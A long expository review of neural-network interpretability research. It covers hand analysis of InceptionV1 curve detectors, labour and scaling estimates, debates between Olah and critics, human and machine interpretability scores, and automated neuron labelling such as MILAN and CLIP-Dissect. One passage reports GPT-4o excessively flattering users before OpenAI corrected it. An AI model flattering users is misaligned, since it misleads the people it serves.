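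This explanation is much shorter than a list of weights and covers a whole family at once. People still had to notice the pattern, choose the number of factors, interpret the two visualizations and look for exceptions. One exception was conv2d2:181, a texture neuron whose spatial structure led them to expect a different arrangement of weights. They also had to work out what the detectors were for. Of the 20 neurons in mixed3b with the strongest connections to the family, eight help to detect boundaries.

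The article does not report how long the work took. The work was presumably quicker than the curve study, since many of the tools already existed, but the article still had five authors. Schubert and Chelsea Voss wrote separate code for the different experiments and designed the figures. They and their colleagues also looked for similar neurons in AlexNet, InceptionV4 and a ResNet, the kind of comparison the group had planned as its third paper on curves.

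### How much of the network the group covered

The two families total 25 neurons, or 0.25% of the roughly 10,000 the group counted in the network. The group understood many more neurons in less detail. In a talk at CVPR 2020, a computer vision conference, Olah reported that the group understood about 3,000 neurons "quite well". In early vision, it had reached about 80% coverage.

*An Overview of Early Vision in InceptionV1* sorts the 1,056 neurons of the first five layers, up to mixed3b, into families such as line detectors, colour-contrast detectors and small circles. The researchers based the families on visualizations, photographs, and the connections to the layers before and after. A few of the circuits are very simple. For example, one neuron in mixed3a detects black-and-white images. Almost all its large weights are negative connections from colour detectors, so it fires when no colour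 is present.

Other parts of the catalogue are less certain. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues describe the families as ad hoc, and say that many are categories of convenience or ones in which they have low confidence. Many neurons in mixed3b were hard to describe neatly. Some seemed to be early steps towards detecting an animal's body parts but still responded to many other things. The group had therefore not necessarily explained every neuron it catalogued.

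These are also the easiest layers, because they are close to the input, the circuits behind them are short, and they have relatively few neurons. If the 80% refers to these 1,056 neurons, about 845 of the 3,000 understood neurons were in early vision, and the other 2,155 made up about 24% of the neurons in later layers. The thread contains no comparable catalogue for those later layers, and Olah does not define "quite well" in his slides, so it is hard to judge what the group knew about them.

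The group had hoped that others would share the work. By the time of Olah's talk, the project's Slack channel had more than 300 members, about 20 of them active, and around ten researchers from several institutions were working on circuits projects. By January 2021, the channel had more than 600 members. The hours these participants worked are unknown and would add to those of the original six.

### From hours to person-years

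If one person works 2,000 hours a year, "thousands of hours" means at least one person-year and probably several. Between the start of 2018 and the publication of *Zoom In*, its six authors had about 13 person-years of combined working time, which is a rough upper limit. They must have spent less than that on this project, since Olah started alone and the others joined later.

The group does not seem to have published a total for its hours. While the work was under way, an outside commentator in an online discussion of AI alignment guessed "probably around 10 person-years". At $250,000 per person-year, that came to $2.5 million to understand a network that would cost about $50 to train. This estimate was rough, and it looks high if it refers to the period before *Zoom In*, because the six authors would have had to work on the project nearly full-time from the beginning. Several person-years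 seems more likely, though that is also an inference from loosely reported hours.

It is also possible to ask what the whole network would cost. None of the totals below comes from the researchers. They extend different levels of effort to 10,000 neurons:

| Depth of study | Assumed time | Total for 10,000 neurons |
|---|---|---|
| A quick look at each neuron | 5 minutes per neuron | 833 hours, or 0.4 person-years |
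| The group's average pace | 40 minutes to 3 hours 20 minutes per neuron | 3 to 17 person-years |
| Hand labelling as for 3b:379 | 800 images per neuron, half a minute each | 33 person-years |
| A detailed study of every family | 3 person-months per ten neurons | 250 person-years |

The five-minute figure is an interpretation of "a few minutes of cursory investigation". The average pace comes from dividing 2,000 to 10,000 hours by the 3,000 neurons the group understood quite well. The figure of three person-months is an assumption, because the researchers reported only "months" and did not say how many people worked on curves at once.

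The highest total is more than 600 times the lowest, so an estimate of the labour is of little use unless it states how deep the understanding has to be. The figure of 250 person-years is probably too high for families as simple as curves. It includes time for inventing the methods again for each family, and it is based on the curve study covering only ten neurons, although the reconstruction involved hundreds. If three person-months were enough to understand 300 neurons, the total would fall to about eight person-years. But testing a neuron that detects dog heads takes more work than testing one that detects curves, and most of the neurons are in the later layers.

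None of these totals includes checking the connections separately. At one minute each, the 24,576 grids of weights in mixed3b's 5×5 branch alone would take about 410 hours, almost half as long as the quick look at every neuron in the network. The group avoided this work by concentrating on the largest weights and explaining families of neurons together. This works well for curve detectors because their weights rotate with the neuron's orientation, so someone who understands one grid can predict many others.

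### How much a glance can show

The researchers anticipated the objection that if ten neurons took months, analysing the whole network would be hopeless. They replied that the basics of a family of neurons are usually easy to understand, and that they had understood the basics of the curve detectors at first glance. Their website, OpenAI Microscope, shows a neuron's feature visualization and dataset examples within seconds, and they considered the two together strong evidence of what the neuron does. On this view, the months of work on curve detectors added detail and certainty but did not change the researchers' basic understanding of what those neurons do.

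Some evidence supports this. The group could not have reached 3,000 neurons if each had needed nearly as much attention as 3b:379. People outside the group can also learn something from a quick look. In the experiment by Borowski and colleagues, participants who saw a few photographs that activated a neuron could usually pick out another that also activated it.

Olah, Cammarata and colleagues also corrected some automatic labels with a few minutes of human attention. They compared their neuron families in mixed3b with the results of Network Dissection. Some neurons looked to them like curve, boundary or eye detectors, but the software had weakly matched these with other concepts, often objects that such an early layer was unlikely to detect. For example, the software's best match for neuron 3b:372 was "cat", but to the researchers it seemed to detect whiskers pointing left.

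But the group's own work includes cases where a first impression was wrong or useless. The high-low frequency detectors made no sense to the researchers until they had studied them. Neuron 4a:406 looks like a detector for upward-facing curves that also responds at two other angles. The photographs that activate it suggest it detects the rims of cups and pans seen from an angle, so the researchers think of it as a detector for tilted circles.

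The curve detectors are also a favourable example, because the group chose them partly for being easy to investigate. To find out how often a glance is enough, researchers would have to label a random sample of neurons quickly, study the same neurons in depth, and count how many labels the closer study confirmed. Neither of the two detailed family studies did this. The claim that a glance usually works therefore depends mostly on the researchers' experience, which is considerable but hard for others to check.

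### Polysemantic neurons and the 2020 challenge

A glance is least reliable for polysemantic neurons, which also add work at every stage. A neuron with five unrelated meanings needs five descriptions, each with its own test images. The grid of weights between two such neurons stands for 25 possible connections, so a neuron with 50 inputs of this kind has 1,250 possible connections to consider. The researcher has only the 50 grids, and none of them shows which of its 25 possible connections the network uses.

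It's also hard to know when the description of a neuron is complete. Someone who has found three meanings may have missed a fourth that appears only in rare images or at weak activations. In his talk, Olah listed several open questions, including how common polysemantic neurons are and whether anyone could detect them without inspecting each neuron by hand. Without answers, nobody could say how much of the remaining 70% of InceptionV1 would be as manageable as the first 30%. The group's average pace is a poor guide to the remaining work if the neurons it had already understood were the easier ones.

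Olah also asked whether there might be "hidden features" that researchers never see because they are always small parts of many neurons. Spending more hours examining neurons one by one would not necessarily reveal them. Later evidence supports his concern, even for the best-studied part of the network. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) applies sparse autoencoders, which split a layer's activations into a larger set of features, and finds additional curve detectors that fill some of the gaps between the known ones.

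At the end of the talk, Olah presented the complete analysis of one network as a challenge. He said that no human understood any non-trivial neural network, and that showing this was possible for just one, "even if it takes immense effort", would profoundly change how people talk about neural networks. He thought InceptionV1 was the obvious choice because the group had already put so much work into it. He did not estimate how long the rest would take. The open questions he listed included how to formalise what it means to "fully understand" a network, and how to extend this style of analysis to very large models or to large numbers of models.

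## The argument that hand analysis cannot scale, and the replies to it, 2020–2026

Olah's challenge in 2020 concerned one small network, and he left open how to extend the work to very large ones. That gap became an argument for automation. The argument is that software will have to do the work, because understanding each neuron or circuit takes expert time, larger models have more neurons and circuits, and few people can analyse them.

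The conclusion needs one more premise. The earlier steps show that a small group cannot explain every part of a large network one at a time, but they don't show that automation is the only way to close the gap. A simple formula helps to compare the alternatives:

$$T = \frac{f\,N\,c}{r\,P}$$

Here $T$ is the time in years, $N$ is the number of neurons, and $f$ is the share of them that someone needs to understand. One explanation takes $c$ person-years and covers $r$ neurons on average, and $P$ people share the work. A larger network raises $N$. Automation lowers $c$, but so would neurons that were easier to interpret. Repeated structure raises $r$, studying only the important parts lowers $f$, and hiring raises $P$. The argument for automation works only if these other changes are too small or too hard to achieve.

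### From 50,000 parameters to 175 billion

In an interview in 2021, Olah agreed that scale was the main drawback of the circuits approach. The largest circuit that researchers had understood really carefully had about 50,000 parameters, he said, while the largest language models had hundreds of billions. For a model with 175 billion parameters, the size of OpenAI's GPT-3, the ratio is

$$\frac{175{,}000{,}000{,}000}{50{,}000} = 3{,}500{,}000$$

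Explaining the whole model would therefore mean explaining 3.5 million circuits of that size. If each took three person-months, the same guess used earlier for a family of curve detectors, the total would be 875,000 person-years, or 875 years for a team of 1,000.

Olah also mentioned that symmetry had simplified the curve circuit about 50-fold. This reduction is possible because the weights rotate with the detectors' orientation. Suppose ten detectors in one layer feed ten in the next, which makes 100 grids of weights. If each grid depends only on the angle between its two detectors, there are ten different grids to understand, and the other 90 are rotated copies. These reductions accumulate when several layers share the symmetry.

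The figure of 3.5 million already includes the saving from symmetry, because the group used the symmetry during the months it spent on the curve circuit. Dividing by 50 to get 70,000 circuits would count that saving twice. The figure therefore assumes that the rest of the model is just as repetitive. If the rest had no symmetry, and effort grew with the number of distinct weights, the work would equal 175 million studies of the curve circuit.

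The saving would probably be smaller in a language model. Photographs contain curves at every angle, so an image classifier needs a detector for each, but rotation has no obvious equivalent in text. Language models may contain other kinds of repeated features, but nobody can assume they would reduce the work by a factor of 50. Even in InceptionV1, the saving is likely to shrink in later layers, where dog-head detectors, for example, come in only two versions, one facing left and one facing right.

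The estimate is also rough because parameter count is a poor guide to how hard a circuit is to understand. But even if three person-months is 100 times too high, the total is still 8,750 person-years.

### Olah's replies in 2021

Olah was still optimistic, and thought that even the existing approach might scale further than people expected, partly because features often seemed to become clearer as models improved. A weak model may lack the capacity to represent the right distinctions, or may have too few neurons to keep unrelated features apart, so it mixes them in ways that are hard to describe. His most rigorous evidence was work by Jacob Hilton, in which models trained on more varied data had features that were easier to interpret.

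His other reason was that circuits reuse certain patterns, which he called motifs, a term from systems biology. Symmetry had been the most useful motif. He also described unions, in which one neuron combines two cases of the same thing, but said that recognising them did not save much effort.

Olah also proposed studying networks at a larger scale. Researchers had noticed clusters of neurons that do similar things, and regions where all the weights follow a systematic pattern, which reminded him of tissues in biology. Someone worried about manipulation could use this structure to find the part of a language model involved in social reasoning, examine it closely, and skip the part that recognises fruit. This might reduce the work by several orders of magnitude. But it requires a reliable map of this structure, which did not exist. A dangerous mechanism could also be in a part the map marks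 as harmless.

More people could also do the work. Very few researchers were analysing circuits, and Olah did not think it would be crazy for 1,000 people to audit an important model systematically, since many people already work on internet security. His interviewer suggested 10,000 or even 100,000. On the estimate above, 100,000 people would need almost nine years to explain the 175-billion-parameter model, but only about a month if they had to understand just 1% of it. Combining these remedies therefore helps much more than using any one alone.

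Olah called automation an option and a good fallback, but not his favourite, partly because he liked the idea of humans understanding things. He also did not fully understand many of the proposals, which tended to combine ideas about circuits with ideas from AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act as people intend. He considered both sets of ideas immature and worried that combining them would add more points of failure. He thought he might become more enthusiastic as the ideas developed.

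He also did not think researchers would always have to study networks one circuit at a time. He compared circuits to mathematical axioms. People rarely reason from axioms directly, but they can reduce a doubtful claim to them. He also hoped fully explaining a few circuits would persuade society that understanding neural networks was possible and worth paying for. If that was the purpose of the curve study, multiplying the labour it took by the size of a language model exaggerates how much work his programme required.

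### Do stronger models have clearer units?

The claim that stronger models are clearer is the easiest of Olah's replies to test. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, tested it on nine image models. The smallest was GoogLeNet, and the largest was ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million parameters. Most of the models were trained on about a million ImageNet images, but two were trained on 400 million captioned images.

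Zimmermann and colleagues picked units at random, so they did not favour ones that were easy to understand. They extended the two-photograph test by Borowski and colleagues. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk saw nine images that activated a unit most strongly and nine that activated it least, either photographs or feature visualizations. They then chose which of two new photographs would activate the unit more. About 30 people judged each unit, and the unit's score was the share of correct answers. The researchers collected more than 130,000 responses on 767 units, and 76,000 of those responses passed all their quality checks.

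None of the newer models was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet. When the reference images were photographs, people chose correctly about 80% of the time for every model, and most of the differences between models were not statistically significant. People did slightly worse on ConvNeXt and the vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, than on GoogLeNet. They scored lower with feature visualizations than with photographs for all nine models, and tended to score lower on the more accurate classifiers.

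A score of 80% may also overstate how well people understood the units. The two new photographs came from opposite extremes of a unit's range, which made the choice as easy as possible. The researchers repeated the test on two models with less extreme photographs, starting with the 99th percentile of activation. Accuracy dropped sharply even after this small change, and with feature visualizations it fell close to chance. The units people understood well in the easy test were not necessarily those they understood best in the harder tests.

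The test measures how well people can predict a unit's responses from pictures. Participants do not have to say what the unit detects, and they never see its weights. A unit with a perfect score could still belong to a circuit that takes months to explain. A polysemantic unit could score well if its strongest activations all come from one of its meanings. The results therefore help assess the first job, describing neurons, but reveal little about how much labour it takes to explain weights or check the explanation.

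These results are also only a partial test of what Olah said. The largest model had just 13 times as many parameters as the smallest, none was a language model, and the test covered only single units. Olah gets some support from the two models trained on 400 million images, where later layers were more legible than earlier ones. This pattern was much weaker in the same designs trained on ImageNet. Zimmermann and colleagues suggest that training on large datasets may help later layers at the expense of earlier ones. But on average the extra scale did not make units clearer, so researchers cannot rely on larger models to reduce the work of describing each neuron.

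The researchers estimated that testing all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units would take more than 200,000 responses and cost about $25,000. They published their data partly so that others could develop a way to measure legibility without human raters.

### The Machine Interpretability Score

Two of the same researchers soon built such a measure with a new colleague. In *Measuring Mechanistic Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (2024), Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel argue that human evaluations take too much time and money and slow down research. They wanted to save the time and money spent testing whether people understand a unit, which is separate from the work of finding out what a unit does, as in the curve study.

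Their Machine Interpretability Score has software take the same test. It uses DreamSim, a model that estimates how similar two images look to people. Let $E^+$ be the images that activate the unit strongly and $E^-$ those that activate it weakly. The two new photographs are $q^+$, the correct answer, and $q^-$. If $s(q,E)$ is the average similarity between a photograph and a set of images, the software's probability of choosing correctly is

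$$p = \sigma\Big(\alpha\big([s(q^+,E^+)-s(q^+,E^-)]-[s(q^-,E^+)-s(q^-,E^-)]\big)\Big)$$

The first bracket is large when the correct photograph looks more like the strong examples than the weak ones. The second makes the same comparison for the wrong photograph, so the software subtracts it. The function $\sigma$ turns the result into a probability, and $\alpha$ controls how far a given difference moves that probability from one half. The researchers fitted only $\alpha$ to human answers, using 5% of the units with human scores. A unit's final score is the average of $p$ over 20 pairs of photographs.

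Across individual units, the scores had a correlation of 0.80 with human results, close to the maximum of about 0.82 that random variation in the human answers allowed. The researchers also tested the score on units that nobody had rated. In GoogLeNet and another network, ResNet-50, they picked the 42 units with the highest scores and the 42 with the lowest, then recruited 236 people to take the test. As predicted, people did best on the highest-scoring units and worst on the lowest-scoring ones.

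With no raters to pay, the researchers could score more than 70 million units in 835 models. They estimated that the same survey with human participants would have cost over a billion dollars. At the price per unit implied by the earlier estimate for GoogLeNet, the cost would have been about a quarter of that. The models' average scores ranged from about 0.80 to 0.91, and more accurate classifiers tended to have less legible units. The same relationship appeared within individual models during training. This is evidence against Olah's suggestion from a far larger sample than the nine models studied in 2023.

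Scores varied much more among units within one network than average scores did across networks. In GoogLeNet, the most interpretable units tested averaged 0.99 and the least interpretable averaged 0.63. An estimate of how long it takes to describe a neuron therefore depends heavily on which neurons the researchers choose.

The score automates the rater's job but not the analyst's, since it does not identify what a unit detects. Analysts could still use it to plan their time, for example by starting with legible units or by identifying units where a quick look is likely to mislead.

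### Foundation models and the problem with the test

Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, found a flaw in the test that both studies used. People can sometimes pick the right photograph by elimination, without knowing what the unit detects. If the images that activate a unit least show corn, and one of the two new photographs also shows corn, the other is probably the answer.

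To measure this effect, they replaced the strongest examples with images from the middle of each unit's range, which carry little information about it. Accuracy should have fallen to 50%, but it fell only to 60.0% for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for ViT-B/32, a vision transformer. In 2023, ResNet-50 had seemed easier to interpret because it scored 83% and the transformer scored 80%. However, the transformer's score was about 26 points above its new baseline, compared with 23 points for ResNet-50.

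The formula for the Machine Interpretability Score seems to allow the same shortcut. Even when the strong examples are uninformative about the unit, the software can favour the correct photograph because the wrong one looks more like the weak examples. Some of the differences among the 835 models may therefore reflect how easy it is to rule out the wrong photograph for each model. The score is probably still useful for finding very clear or very unclear units, but small differences between models are harder to trust.

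Colin and colleagues replaced the two-way choice with tasks that have no wrong option to eliminate. They also used features from sparse autoencoders instead of neurons, to avoid polysemantic units. Participants saw a feature visualization and nine photographs with heat maps showing where the feature was active. Some then clicked on the place in a new image where they expected the feature to appear. Others described the feature in their own words, and software measured how similar their descriptions were to one another. The researchers analysed about 13,400 responses from 377 people.

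They compared two vision transformers trained with labelled images, ViT-S and the larger ViT-B, with four foundation models, which are general-purpose models that developers adapt to many tasks. The median scores were:

| Model | Type | Finding the feature (chance is 50) | Agreement between descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | Trained with labels | 80.3 | 0.493 |
| ViT-B | Trained with labels | 86.0 | 0.519 |
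| DINOv2 | Foundation model | 71.0 | 0.433 |
| DINOv3 | Foundation model | 79.6 | 0.458 |
| CLIP | Foundation model | 79.7 | 0.440 |
| SigLIP | Foundation model | 71.4 | 0.443 |

All four foundation models did worse than ViT-B, the labelled model of matching size. ViT-B did better than the smaller ViT-S, as Olah would have expected, but that is only one pair of models.

Colin and colleagues found no significant correlation between their legibility scores and performance on three vision benchmarks, and they conclude that legibility is unrelated to capability. The lack of a significant correlation across only six models is weak evidence that no relationship exists. The correlations for classification and for segmentation (outlining objects) were all negative, between −0.48 and −0.77. The results do not support the hope that more capable models are easier to understand.

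Legibility was much more closely related to whether a feature was active in a small, well-defined part of the image. DINOv3, whose training encourages local features, scored well above DINOv2 at finding the feature. This suggests another alternative to automation, which is training models to be easier for people to understand. Zimmermann and colleagues had also called for this in 2023. It might reduce the labour needed for each explanation, but it would not help with existing models, and researchers still have to test whether it makes models less capable.

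The study also shows that replacing neurons with clearer features leaves many more units to describe. The sparse autoencoders for the five larger models each produced 7,680 features from a single layer, about as many as all the neurons in InceptionV1, though each feature may take less time to describe than a polysemantic neuron.

### The case for automating hypotheses

Olah treated automation as a fallback, but several critics thought the field depended on it. In *Toward Transparent AI* (2022), Räuker, Ho and colleagues reviewed over 300 works on the inner structure of neural networks. They objected that many successes of circuit analysis were on toy models and had "involved intensive effort from human experts". They thought future methods would probably need automation to be useful in practice.

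As an example, the critics cited the InceptionV1 curve detector study, in which experts had spent many hours explaining how part of the network performs a very simple task. They wrote, "Ideally, humans should be used for screening interpretations instead of generating them." They also suggested producing and testing hypotheses with techniques from program synthesis, in which software writes programs to meet a specification.

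Räuker and colleagues did not claim that automation was the only remedy. Their survey describes pruning methods that can remove almost 99% of a network's weights with little loss of performance, which would leave far fewer connections to explain. But in one study they cite, pruning did not make individual neurons easier to interpret. They also discuss the hypothesis that different networks learn similar features. If so, a detailed study of InceptionV1 could help explain other networks, which would make the labour easier to justify.

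They also complained that researchers in the field tend to present their most successful examples. They wanted researchers to apply their methods to randomly chosen neurons and tasks, or to difficult ones picked by an adversary. The same complaint applies to any cost estimate based on the curve detectors, which were a favourable example.

Stephen Casper, a co-author of the survey, made a stronger argument in 2023. He considered the curve study unusually thorough and found its conclusions convincing, but objected to the choice of problem. He thought the hardest part of explaining a network was coming up with a good hypothesis about its mechanism, and that researchers had avoided this difficulty by studying tasks simple enough for a person to guess the answer. But people use neural networks mainly for problems that nobody knows how to solve by writing a program. Casper concluded that generating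 hypotheses automatically seemed to be the only hope for scaling this kind of research, and the only part of it that AI safety researchers should prioritise.

If Casper is right, hiring 100,000 analysts would not solve the problem, because they might all fail to think of the right mechanism. That would supply part of the premise missing from the argument for automation. The high-low frequency detectors are a partial counterexample, since Olah's group explained them without having expected to find them. Automation does not remove the difficulty either. Casper compared the problem to program synthesis and to translating between programming languages, both of which are hard. He thought it might become easier if researchers first trained networks to be more interpretable.

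One reader replied to Casper's argument that full automation was too strict a standard, because human thought is so useful. The reader suggested asking how quickly the human work grows with network size, and aiming for work that stays constant or grows only logarithmically. Going from 10,000 to 10 million neurons would multiply the work by 1,000 if it grew in proportion to the number of neurons, but by only 1.75 if it grew with the logarithm.

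If a person has to check each neuron description that software writes, the human work still grows in proportion to the number of neurons. At one minute per description, checking 10 million would take about 83 person-years. Human screening therefore solves the scaling problem only if people can check a sample or software can pick out the few cases that need attention.

### Can a large model have a usable explanation?

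Other critics accept that hand analysis is too slow but do not think automation is the answer. Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, cite DeepMind's 2023 analysis of Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model. Researchers spent months finding a group of components that seemed to perform one task, but those components did worse when the format of the task changed slightly.

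More fundamentally, Hendrycks and Hiscott object that large models are complex systems, in which behaviour emerges from huge numbers of weak interactions. On this view, researchers should not expect to explain a model by following every neuron, just as meteorologists do not predict the weather by following every molecule. The weights of an advanced model take up terabytes, at least a billion times more than the perhaps one kilobyte of explanation a person can work with. If such a short explanation were possible, they argue, the model itself could probably be much smaller. They also warn that a summary would leave out unusual cases, where safety problems often arise.

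If this is correct, automating the analysis would only produce unusable explanations more quickly. Hendrycks and Hiscott want the field to reduce its work on mechanistic interpretability and study models from the top down. They favour representation engineering, which Hendrycks helped to develop. Researchers using this method find patterns of activity across many neurons and adjust them to change a model's behaviour. They have used it to make models more honest without tracing the circuits involved.

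The objection about length is much stronger against a single summary of a whole model than against explanations of its parts. An engineer can use a long manual without memorising it. Olah's short program that sets the curve circuit's weights also showed that a compact explanation can sometimes replace tens of thousands of parameters. But the program left out many small weights, and nobody knows how often those matter in unusual cases, so Hendrycks and Hiscott's warning partly applies to it too.

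Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, rejects the idea that complexity makes networks impossible to understand. He points out that they are closed, deterministic systems that people built, so they should be easier to study than living things, which biologists have not given up on. If current methods fail, he sees that as a reason to look for better ones. The comparison with biology is fair for experiments, because researchers can record every activation in a network and repeat a test exactly. It does not answer the labour argument, because good experiments on each part do not reduce the number of parts to analyse.

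Potts also defends the field's practical record. In 2013, Zeiler and Fergus used a new method of analysing image classifiers to find a classifier that set a new standard on ImageNet. But he concedes that interpretability has not come close to making AI safer. When OpenAI's GPT-4o began to flatter users excessively, people noticed from its behaviour, and OpenAI fixed the problem by changing the model's training and system prompt. As far as the public knows, circuit analysis played no part. If his livelihood depended on judging a model's risks, Potts would rely for now on teams of people and AI systems that try to make it misbehave. He would also invest in interpretability for the long term, because he expects such tests to become less reliable as the stakes rise.

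## Describing vision neurons in open vocabulary, 2020–2025

Network Dissection could label neurons only with names from its dataset, Broden. From 2020, while Olah and his critics argued about scale, other researchers loosened this restriction, first by combining the existing names and later by using software to write new phrases. The new methods mostly automate the first job, describing what a neuron responds to.

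### Formulas built from a fixed list

In *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, Mu and Andreas (2020) kept Network Dissection's masks and IoU score but allowed the label to be a formula. Their software joins Broden's concepts with AND, OR and NOT, so a neuron that fires for water unless the water is blue gets the label "(water OR river) AND NOT blue". There are far too many formulas to try them all, so the software keeps the ten best found so far, extends each with one more concept, scores the results, and again keeps the best ten.

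They applied this to the 512 neurons in the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-18 trained on scenes. The average IoU rose from 0.059 for single concepts to 0.099 for formulas of up to ten concepts. One neuron that Network Dissection labelled "bullring" turned out to detect sports fields in general, except football fields. But people still have to interpret some of the formulas. For example, "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape" makes sense only to someone who looks at the images and sees vertical rails, which Broden has no label for.

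*Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (2025) points out that the search can also miss the best formula. In *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023) made the more basic objection that the formulas describe only a neuron's highest activations, and they extended the method to several ranges of activation.

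### MILAN: learning from human descriptions

Hernandez, Schwettmann and colleagues (2022), in *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features*, described neurons without a fixed list of concepts. Their method, MILAN, writes a short phrase for each neuron, such as "the top boundaries of horizontal objects". To train it, they first had to collect descriptions from people.

Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk described about 20,000 neurons from seven networks, including image classifiers and image generators. For each neuron, software found the 15 images that activated it most and highlighted the active regions. Three workers then each wrote one sentence summarising what those regions showed, producing about 60,000 descriptions. Each description took around 30 seconds and paid $0.08, so the whole collection took about 500 hours and cost $4,800 in wages.

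That is a quarter of a person-year for twice as many neurons as InceptionV1 has. The workers only glanced at each neuron and never looked at weights. As with Broden, people do this work only once, and the software can then describe neurons in other networks.

A model that learns to imitate such descriptions tends to choose safe, general phrases. MILAN counters this by scoring each candidate description $d$ for a set of image regions $E$ as follows:

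$$\mathrm{score}(d)=\log p(d\mid E)-\lambda\log p(d)$$

Here $p(d\mid E)$ is the probability that a person would write $d$ about these regions, and $p(d)$ is the probability that a person would write it about any neuron. MILAN estimates both with models trained on the workers' descriptions. When $\lambda$ is 1, the score is the pointwise mutual information between the description and the regions, which measures how much more likely the description becomes once the regions are known.

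Suppose a neuron fires on grass near animals. In this example, which uses invented probabilities, people write "animals" 10% of the time for the neuron's regions and 5% of the time for neurons in general. They write "grass near animals" 4% of the time for these regions but only 0.01% of the time in general. A captioning model that used only $p(d\mid E)$ would choose "animals". With $\lambda$ at 0.2, the value that Hernandez and colleagues used, "animals" scores −1.70 and "grass near animals" scores −1.38, so the more specific phrase is chosen. Hernandez and colleagues did not use the full penalty because it also discourages common words like "the" and produces clumsy phrases.

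"Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features" tested MILAN by comparing its phrases with human descriptions of neurons in networks it had not seen during training. The comparison used BERTScore, which measures how similar two texts are in meaning. On four networks, MILAN scored between 0.31 and 0.38, Network Dissection between 0.21 and 0.25, and compositional explanations no more than 0.03. Removing MILAN's penalty for common phrases lowered its scores slightly.

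These scores are weak evidence. Bai, Iyer and colleagues (2024) found in *Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models* that labelling every neuron "depictions" would beat every real method on the same human descriptions. They suspect that vague labels score well because the annotators disagreed so much. MILAN's phrases are plainer than the human ones, averaging 2.7 words against 4.5. Some are wrong, such as "noodle dishes" for a neuron that responds to brass instruments and other objects.

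A practical test gives better evidence that the labels carry information. Hernandez and colleagues trained a classifier on pictures, half of which had the correct class name written in the corner. Its accuracy was 58.8% on test pictures with random class names in the corner. MILAN's descriptions mentioned text, words or letters for 300 of the 1,024 neurons examined. Deleting 13 of these raised accuracy by 4.9 points. The gain was 3.1 points when the researchers did not use the misleading pictures to decide when to stop deleting. Deleting neurons without regard to their labels raised accuracy by less than one point.

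### CLIP-Dissect: matching neurons to words

*CLIP-Dissect* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2022) avoided collecting descriptions by using CLIP, a model OpenAI had trained on pictures and their captions. CLIP turns pictures and text into vectors, and its training makes the vectors of a picture and its caption similar. It can therefore estimate how well any word fits any picture, even an unlabelled one.

CLIP-Dissect needs a network, a collection of images and a list of words, which by default is the 20,000 most common English words. The vocabulary is still a list, but anyone can change it by editing a text file, whereas adding a concept to Broden means labelling pixels.

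The software first builds a table with one row per image and one column per concept. If $I_i$ is CLIP's vector for image $i$ and $T_j$ its vector for concept $j$, the entry is

$$P_{ij}=I_i\cdot T_j$$

It then runs the same images through the network being studied and records the neuron's average activation across each image. For neuron $k$, this gives a list $q_k$ with one number per image. Finally, it compares $q_k$ with each column of the table and chooses the concept whose column matches best.

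The following invented example has four images and three concepts:

| Image | Neuron's activation | "stripes" | "zebra" | "umbrella" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zebra | 9 | 0.28 | 0.32 | 0.14 |
| Striped shirt | 8 | 0.30 | 0.18 | 0.16 |
| Lawn | 1 | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.04 |
| Kitchen | 0 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.05 |

A person would probably say that this neuron detects stripes. Cosine similarity, an obvious way to compare the columns, measures whether two lists of numbers have the same proportions. It gives 0.89 for "stripes", 0.90 for "zebra" and 0.96 for "umbrella". "Umbrella" scores highest even though it fits none of the pictures, because its small values happen to follow the activations, while the values of "stripes" for the lawn and the kitchen are too high. Cosine similarity also did badly in real tests, and Oikarinen and Weng think it gives too much weight to images that barely activate the neuron.

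Their preferred measure, SoftWPMI, is closer to MILAN's score. It first turns each row of the table into probabilities:

$$p(t_j\mid x_i)=\frac{e^{aP_{ij}}}{\sum_m e^{aP_{im}}}$$

The constant $a$ controls how strongly the best-fitting concept dominates. With $a$ at 10, the zebra picture scores 0.37 for "stripes", 0.54 for "zebra" and 0.09 for "umbrella". The shirt scores 0.65, 0.19 and 0.16. Because these are the images that activate the neuron, their scores are multiplied, and "stripes" now ranks first with 0.24, ahead of "zebra" with 0.11 and "umbrella" with 0.01.

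The full formula adds a weight for each image and a penalty for common concepts:

$$\mathrm{sim}(t_j,q_k)=\sum_i\log\big(1+w_i[p(t_j\mid x_i)-1]\big)-\lambda\log p(t_j)$$

The weight $w_i$ is the confidence that image $i$ is an example of what the neuron detects. In the small example it was 1 for the first two images and 0 for the others. In practice it falls from 0.998 for the image with the highest activation to 0.97 for the hundredth, and is zero for the rest. The last term estimates how well the concept fits the other neurons in the layer. With $\lambda$ at 1, the neuron in the example would be labelled "zebra" if "stripes" were more than about 2.2 times as common across the layer. CLIP-Dissect also labelled a real neuron in ResNet-152 "zebra" although it probably detects stripes, but the cause may have been different.

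### How accurate and how fast it is

Oikarinen and Weng tested accuracy on output neurons, because each one stands for a known class. For a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, CLIP-Dissect picked the right name out of 1,000 for 95.0% of them. With cosine similarity, the figure was 15.9%. For a network trained on scenes, CLIP-Dissect correctly named 58.05% of the output neurons whose classes appear in Broden. Network Dissection correctly named 43.82%, even though it used pixel labels and CLIP-Dissect did not.

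Output neurons are the easiest to describe, because training gives each one a single meaning that already has a name. For 500 randomly chosen hidden neurons, two evaluators judged whether the labels fitted the ten images that activated each neuron most. The labels earned 65.5% of the possible marks, with half marks for a partial fit. Layer averages ranged from 41% to about 82% and were generally highest for the earliest layer.

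Even good labels described only a small part of a neuron's behaviour. Oikarinen and Weng found that especially clear labels mostly fitted images from the top 0.1% of a neuron's activations, while images from the top 1% and 5% were often only loosely related to the label. Cammarata labelled a curve detector by hand to guard against this problem.

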